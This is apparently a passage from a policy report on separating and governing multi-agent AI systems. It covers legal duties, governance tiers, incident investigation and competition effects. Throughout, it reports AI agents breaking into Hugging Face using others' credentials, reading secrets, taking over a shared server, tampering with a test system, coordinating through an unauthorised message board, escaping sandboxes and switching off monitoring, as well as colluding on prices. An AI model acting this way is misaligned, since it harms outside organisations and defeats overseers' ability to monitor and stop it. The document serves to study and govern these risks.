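Even a well-designed market protects people only if agents use it. A company can require its own agents to trade through a supervised gateway, but if its competitors' agents deal with one another directly, trade may move to that faster, cheaper route. Tomašev and colleagues therefore treat permeability as something no single company controls. A company that seals its part of the boundary bears the full loss of business, but a crisis that starts among its competitors' agents can still reach its customers.

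## Who is responsible for keeping AI systems apart, and why?

For now, most of the responsibility for keeping AI agents apart falls on the companies that operate them. The main laws that apply to agents hold companies responsible for results, such as a leak of personal data or price fixing, but don't require them to separate their agents. Separation is one way to avoid those results, or to show afterwards who caused them. But no company can make its competitors separate their agents, so some of the responsibility has to fall on whoever sets the rules they share.

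### Tracing harm and stopping it

When Hugging Face discovered its break-in, it could see the damage but didn't know whose agents had done it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised its models were responsible. Requiring every agent to carry its owner's identity would probably not have helped much, because these agents were using other people's credentials. OpenAI was better placed to trace them because it had the records of every run.

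Failures can also be hard to trace when nobody is attacking the system. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* gives the example of a contractor who asks a company chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes on the request accurately, but leaves out the departure airport and the class of ticket. A second agent, which handles the booking, assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, which is usually true, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. Neither agent's log shows an obvious fault. To find the cause, the company would need a record of what the booking agent had inferred as well as what it had received. If the two agents shared an account, the company might not know which one had bought the ticket.

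Operators also need to be able to stop one agent without stopping everything else. Suppose a hospital has one agent that assigns beds and another that orders medicines, and both use the same account. If the bed agent malfunctions, suspending the account also stops the medicine orders, so staff may hesitate to do it. One expert surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* feared that people would depend so heavily on millions of interacting agents that they couldn't "just turn it off" to find out what is wrong.

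Hesitation and confusion can give AI agents time to do more damage. According to OpenAI's timeline, its monitoring raised an alert at 12:03 UTC on July 19, and staff began stopping the cybersecurity test at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from a company store and took control of a computer that ran the package server. Staff eventually disabled the whole test across the research environment, not just the runs in which agents had misbehaved.

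### Personal data and prices

European data-protection law lets an organisation collect personal data for a stated purpose and generally forbids it to reuse the data for an incompatible one. It also requires the organisation to hold no more data than it needs. Agents that share a memory make both duties harder to meet.

An expert in the same survey pointed out, for example, that schools now use AI for tutoring, grading and monitoring exams, and that these agents could combine data across platforms. A tutoring agent may have data showing that a pupil works slowly late in the day, and an exam agent may have video of the pupil's movements. Together they might infer a medical condition that neither was supposed to detect. Keeping the two sets of data apart makes this less likely, and makes it easier for the school to delete one pupil's records on request or work out whose data has leaked.

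Separation can also protect a company from accusations of price-fixing. If its pricing agent has no private channel to a rival's agent, the company has some evidence that it set its prices alone. But separation doesn't prevent tacit collusion. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* gives the example of two companies' agents that match each other's one-dollar price increases without exchanging a message.

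### Tests that decide what gets released

OpenAI runs tests such as ExploitGym before releasing a model, partly to decide what safeguards the model needs. A contaminated score can therefore lead to a bad decision about a product that millions of people use. During the July 19 intrusion, an agent replaced part of the test system with a version that agents controlled. Other agents were connecting to that version, so their results could have depended on what the first agent had done.

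An agent that gets help during a test looks more dangerous than it is, and one whose test is sabotaged may look safer than it is. A regulator or customer who sees only the final score can't tell whether either has happened. Of all the governance reasons for separation, preventing these errors depends least on other companies, because the developer chooses the machines, the tasks and the agents.

### From one company to the open internet

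*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the research group Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government in August 2026, divides deployments into three tiers based on the minimum set of rules that binds any two agents that interact.

Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent. Suppose a retailer has one agent that forecasts demand and another that places orders. The retailer can read both agents' logs, change their permissions, give one of them a different model, or return the whole system to an earlier state. Since the agents aren't working for rivals, the retailer's main worries are misunderstandings and errors that spread.

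Federated governance begins when several organisations put agents into a shared environment under agreed rules. The retailer might let its ordering agent negotiate with a supplier's agent in an online marketplace. It can still inspect its own agent, but if the supplier's agent bluffs about how much stock is left, the retailer can't read that agent's reasoning or retrain it. It has to rely on the marketplace, which could require testing before an agent joins, keep a register of owners and settle disputes. Gradient compares this to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which involves two regulators and two air traffic control systems but is routine because the countries share a framework. The marketplace may also see things no member can, such as many agents changing their prices at once.

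In an open environment, no central body governs the agents. If the retailer's agent looks for new suppliers on the open internet, it may meet one malicious agent posing as four satisfied customers who vouch for one another. This is called a Sybil attack. A system that limited each person to one basic identity would make such attacks harder, but someone other than the retailer would have to build and run it, and little of it exists yet.

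| What the retailer can do | Its own agents | Shared marketplace | Open internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the other agent's logs | Yes | Only if the shared rules require it | No |
| Find out who owns the other agent | Yes | Through the marketplace's register | Only if it can verify the claim |
| Stop the other agent | Yes | No, though the marketplace might | No |
| Cut off its own agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |

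Isolation, the last of these powers, is the only one an operator keeps at every tier, so it becomes more important as the operator's other options disappear. It also means giving up more where those options are gone, because the retailer went onto the open internet to find suppliers, and isolation would make them harder to reach.

Gradient describes two ways a company can run an AI agent in an open environment. It can restrict the agent to narrow goals and few tools, which suits something like a customer service portal. Or it can give the agent more freedom but have it deal only with agents that verifiably follow the same voluntary standards. Gradient calls the second approach polycentric governance and warns that it brings new risks. For example, agents might manipulate the registers meant to show that they can be trusted.

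A company can easily misjudge which tier it is in. A help desk built for human customers seems to fall under singular governance until a customer sends an AI agent to complain, because the company doesn't control that agent.

The tiers also don't always fit real cases. Gradient writes that an organisation enters a tier through its decisions about deployment, not because of what its technology can do. OpenAI's agents are a counterexample. They began in a system that OpenAI alone governed and reached the open internet against its wishes. OpenAI had the authority to read every log and stop every run, but for weeks the people with that authority didn't know what they needed to stop. An operator has to monitor a system to make use of its authority over it.

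Gradient makes no policy recommendations. It identifies who could act on each risk, and where nobody is currently in a position to.

### What the law requires

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has legally required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine them. Collusion between models comes up in a voluntary companion document, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, while Meta declined.

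The code lists tendencies to collude, miscoordinate or come into conflict with other AI systems among the possible sources of systemic risk. Signatories have to take these into account when they look for risks, but the code doesn't require them to keep their models apart. The closest requirement is for security measures, including sandboxes to guard against models that might copy themselves out or sabotage their developer. These measures are meant to protect a company from its own model, and any protection they give one model from another is a side effect.

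The Act also requires that a person be able to interrupt high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, for example with a stop button. The deadlines for these systems are later than those for general-purpose models. Each system is easier to stop when it is separate from the others, although the Act doesn't specify how to make this possible.

Competition law is also binding, and it is much older. American and European law both forbid competitors to agree on prices, whether in person or through software. In 2015, an American who sold posters on Amazon pleaded guilty to agreeing with rivals to coordinate their prices using algorithms. The sellers had made the agreement themselves and used the software to carry it out.

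If two AI agents agree on a minimum price without their owners' knowledge, it is harder to say whether the owners have made an agreement. European Commission guidelines treat a pricing algorithm as under the company's control, much like an employee, so the company can't escape liability by blaming the software. American law is less settled because the Sherman Act targets contracts and conspiracies. Neither European nor American law generally forbids a seller from matching a rival's public prices without an agreement.

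Some recent measures come close to requiring separation. In 2024, the US Justice Department accused RealPage, a software company, of helping landlords coordinate rents by feeding their private data into a common pricing tool. A settlement proposed in November 2025 would let landlords keep sharing the tool but bar it from using competitors' current private data to set rents. California went further with a law that took effect in January 2026. It prohibits using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and it prohibits pressuring others to adopt the algorithm's prices.

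The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI agents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report certain critical incidents to the state. For example, they must report a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law has no separate category for unauthorised communication between agents, so a company would have to report agents using a secret message board only if the incident fit one of the existing definitions.

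### What governments only advise

Most official documents that directly discuss multi-agent systems are advisory. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has asked companies and researchers for information about agent security, treating threats from several agents as a separate topic, and plans further guidance. Several national cybersecurity agencies, including Australia's, have jointly warned organisations about cascading failures and unexpected behaviour when agents interact.

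Singapore's framework for agents, from its Infocomm Media Development Authority, is also voluntary. It notes that coordination between agents can produce unpredictable outcomes. In a case study of OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, the authority recommended keeping the off switch separate from the agent and out of its reach, such as in the infrastructure that runs the agent.

A company can ignore this advice without breaking the law. The advice may still matter if something goes wrong, because a court deciding whether the company took reasonable care could look at what governments and other companies were recommending at the time. Customers can also make the advice binding on a supplier by writing it into the contract.

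### What experts agree on

The Singapore Consensus of 2026, to which more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, divides the work of keeping multi-agent systems stable between the developers of agents and the organisations that use them. Developers should set rules for how agents delegate and share information, and work out how errors could spread. The organisations should test how the agents behave together, even if each agent has passed its own tests. Both share responsibility for controls over the whole system, and for testing across deployments that use the same models, tools or infrastructure.

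This is a sensible division, but the last part is the hardest, and no single party is responsible for it. In the OpenAI incident, one company filled all the roles and still missed the problem. When the agents, the model and the package server belong to three companies, each can reasonably expect another to notice a problem. The consensus describes multi-agent stability as one of the less mature principles for managing agents.

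*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds, read one another's reasoning and can revise their answers. Of these experts, 109 reported expertise in multi-agent risks, a broad category that included conflict, collusion and cascading failures. For each of the 24 kinds of AI risk in the survey, including multi-agent risks, the average estimate was at least a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2030, even if companies and governments took pragmatic precautions. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or losses of more than $100 billion.

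These figures are best treated as a measure of the experts' concern. The experts rated only risks they knew about, and specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with good track records do. The survey also ended in November 2025, months before the attack on Hugging Face. It didn't cover which precautions would work, so governments can't use it to judge whether separation is worthwhile.

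Across nearly all the risks, the experts assigned most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They assigned much less to users and the public, whom they judged most vulnerable.

Experts disagreed about how much responsibility for multi-agent risks falls on companies that provide computing power, networks and data. One argued that these providers are highly responsible, because much of the traffic between agents and their tools passes over their networks, where they could require authentication for sensitive requests. The survey describes this as largely a disagreement about values. More data won't settle how to divide blame between whoever ran the agent and whoever carried its messages.

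OpenAI hosted a package server developed by JFrog and let thousands of agents share it. The server had security flaws, but most people would hold OpenAI more responsible than JFrog because OpenAI had chosen to use it for something it wasn't designed to do. If a cloud company had sold the same server as a safe way to isolate agents, that company might bear more of the responsibility.

### Who decides that agents are out of line?

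When staff saw the message board in June, OpenAI had no settled procedure for agents that teamed up without permission. It now plans a set of triggers based on severity, including unauthorised coordination between agents or between separate runs, attempts to cross boundaries, and attempts to get around another company's security.

The plan also specifies more clearly who must respond and who may make major decisions, such as pausing the activity, isolating systems, telling affected outsiders and allowing work to restart. OpenAI is building a way to end a test automatically if alerted staff don't respond within a short time, so that safety doesn't depend on one person waking up when agents work through the night.

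The triggers address a real cause of the incident, but OpenAI will define the severity levels, apply them and judge whether it applied them well. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety with some independence from management, though this isn't the same as oversight by an outsider who can ask for the records.

#### METR's proposal

Shortly after OpenAI disclosed the incident, METR, whose staff later helped investigate it, called for something closer to that. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log all incidents in which agents clearly violate their developers' or users' intentions, and to investigate the worst in depth. It wants independent researchers to lead these investigations or at least review them thoroughly. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions in a May 2026 report. Some of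 the agents had escaped from sandboxes or tried to hide what they had done.

A full investigation would cover which models took part, what safeguards were running, whether instances colluded, and whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances. It would also cover whether particular training runs had caused the behaviour and whether the developer's remedy would fix it. METR accepts that this could take months and suggests publishing narrower findings first.

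The investigation at OpenAI fell well short of this standard.

| What METR wants investigators to have | What they had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | No access to the research model that drove the attack |
| Complete transcripts or environments | About 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from July 7 or later |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | No examination of how training had produced the behaviour |

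Critics argued that the arrangement should not be called independent. OpenAI set the dates and the questions, could remove confidential material, and can decide whether to invite the same investigators again. The investigators stand by their conclusions, but they admitted worrying about discouraging future invitations, which is the problem the critics described.

Some critics want an equivalent of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes. Airlines can't refuse its investigations, whereas METR's proposal depends on companies agreeing to take part, and companies with more to hide have less reason to agree. American law also keeps the board's reports out of lawsuits for damages, to separate finding the cause from assigning blame. Companies might be more open with an AI investigator under a similar rule, and victims could still sue using other evidence.

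### California's lawsuit

California has been more adversarial. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation of OpenAI in September 2026, served a subpoena on September 30, and sued on November 16. The state now calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Bonta is relying on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law, which protects rights that a community shares. Neither is specifically about separating agents. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the business it oversees. The state alleges that they ignored warning signs, failed to monitor their experiments adequately and misled the public about safety.

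According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 publicly. If that is right, outsiders have been judging how often isolation fails from about a third of the cases. But "lost control" could cover anything from a brief, harmless visit to a forbidden website to a break-in at another company, so the count is of little use until the court sees what the incidents were.

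The state wants court orders ending the alleged practices. It also wants any profits from them and $2,500 from each defendant per violation. If the court counted each of the 53 or so undisclosed incidents as one violation, the penalties would total about $265,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. But California courts have sometimes counted a violation for each person misled, and counting that way, a million people misled would mean $2.5 billion per defendant. The court orders could matter more than the money, because an order telling OpenAI how to isolate its agents could become the most specific legal requirement of its kind, though it would bind only one company.

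OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that California's lawsuit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to OpenAI's technical report, the outside investigation and the company's stronger safeguards, and said OpenAI would keep working with the attorney general on industry-wide standards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

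Pusateri is right that the problem is wider than OpenAI. METR's 44 incidents involved agents from several developers, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 went after real targets in the British tests. But this answers only part of the complaint. The state also says that OpenAI missed warnings, and the best evidence is OpenAI's own account of staff seeing the message board in May and again on June 27. Knowing that other companies had similar problems could even make the attack easier to foresee.

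The suit also gives companies a reason not to look for or disclose problems with their agents, because the state can use what they publish as evidence. Boone reports that Bonta cites OpenAI's own disclosure in October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. A duty to report incidents would reduce this problem by penalising silence too. The duty would work best with a clear definition of unauthorised coordination, so that companies couldn't avoid reporting by classing a message board as a minor security fault.

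### Would separation rules favour large companies?

Rules about separation could make the AI industry less competitive. Suppose a rule required every company that runs agents to use separate machines, keep detailed logs and pay for an annual audit, at a total cost of $2 million a year. A company with revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.02% of it. A start-up with revenue of $10 million would spend 20%, and might give up.

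Large companies could also use safety as a reason to shut out rivals' agents. In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity to stop its agent from shopping on Amazon for users. Amazon said the agent disguised itself and created security risks, and Perplexity accused Amazon of bullying. Both could have a point. An online shop has good reasons to want to know which visitors are agents, but Amazon also sells its own AI shopping tools. A law that let every platform exclude any agent it considered unsafe would let companies like Amazon make that judgement about their competitors' agents.

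The same concern applies to the voluntary standards that Gradient describes for the open internet. If agents deal only with others that meet a standard, whoever controls the standard or the register of approved agents can decide who gets to trade.

A separation rule that left two or three companies running most of the world's agents might reduce one risk while increasing the risk from concentrated power. That is a safety concern, though not a reason to dismiss safety rules. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe from the concentration of power at 18% if nothing changes and 11% with pragmatic precautions. Such a rule could also leave more agents running on the same few models, with the same weaknesses.

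Having no rules has a similar drawback. The survey points out that a developer who slows down for safety bears the full burden while everyone else shares the benefit. A company that isolates its agents carefully will ship later than one that doesn't. If all companies must meet the same standard, the careful one is no longer at a disadvantage.

Regulators can limit the harm to competition by basing duties on what agents can reach and how many run together, not on the size of the company. A start-up with three agents that summarise documents would then have few duties, while anyone running a thousand agents with hacking tools and a shared server would have many, whatever their revenue. Regulators could also put more of the burden on providers of shared services, who can build good isolation once and sell it to many small customers. That would leave small companies dependent on a few providers,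 so they would need to be able to switch.

Rules can require separation between AI systems and still let them connect. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires WhatsApp to let users of other messaging services exchange messages with its own users, while preserving the security of those messages. A similar rule for agents could require a platform to accept any agent that identifies its owner, uses a published message format and stays within its permissions, and allow it to refuse any agent that doesn't. An independent body would have to hear complaints, because the platform would still decide which agents had broken the rules.
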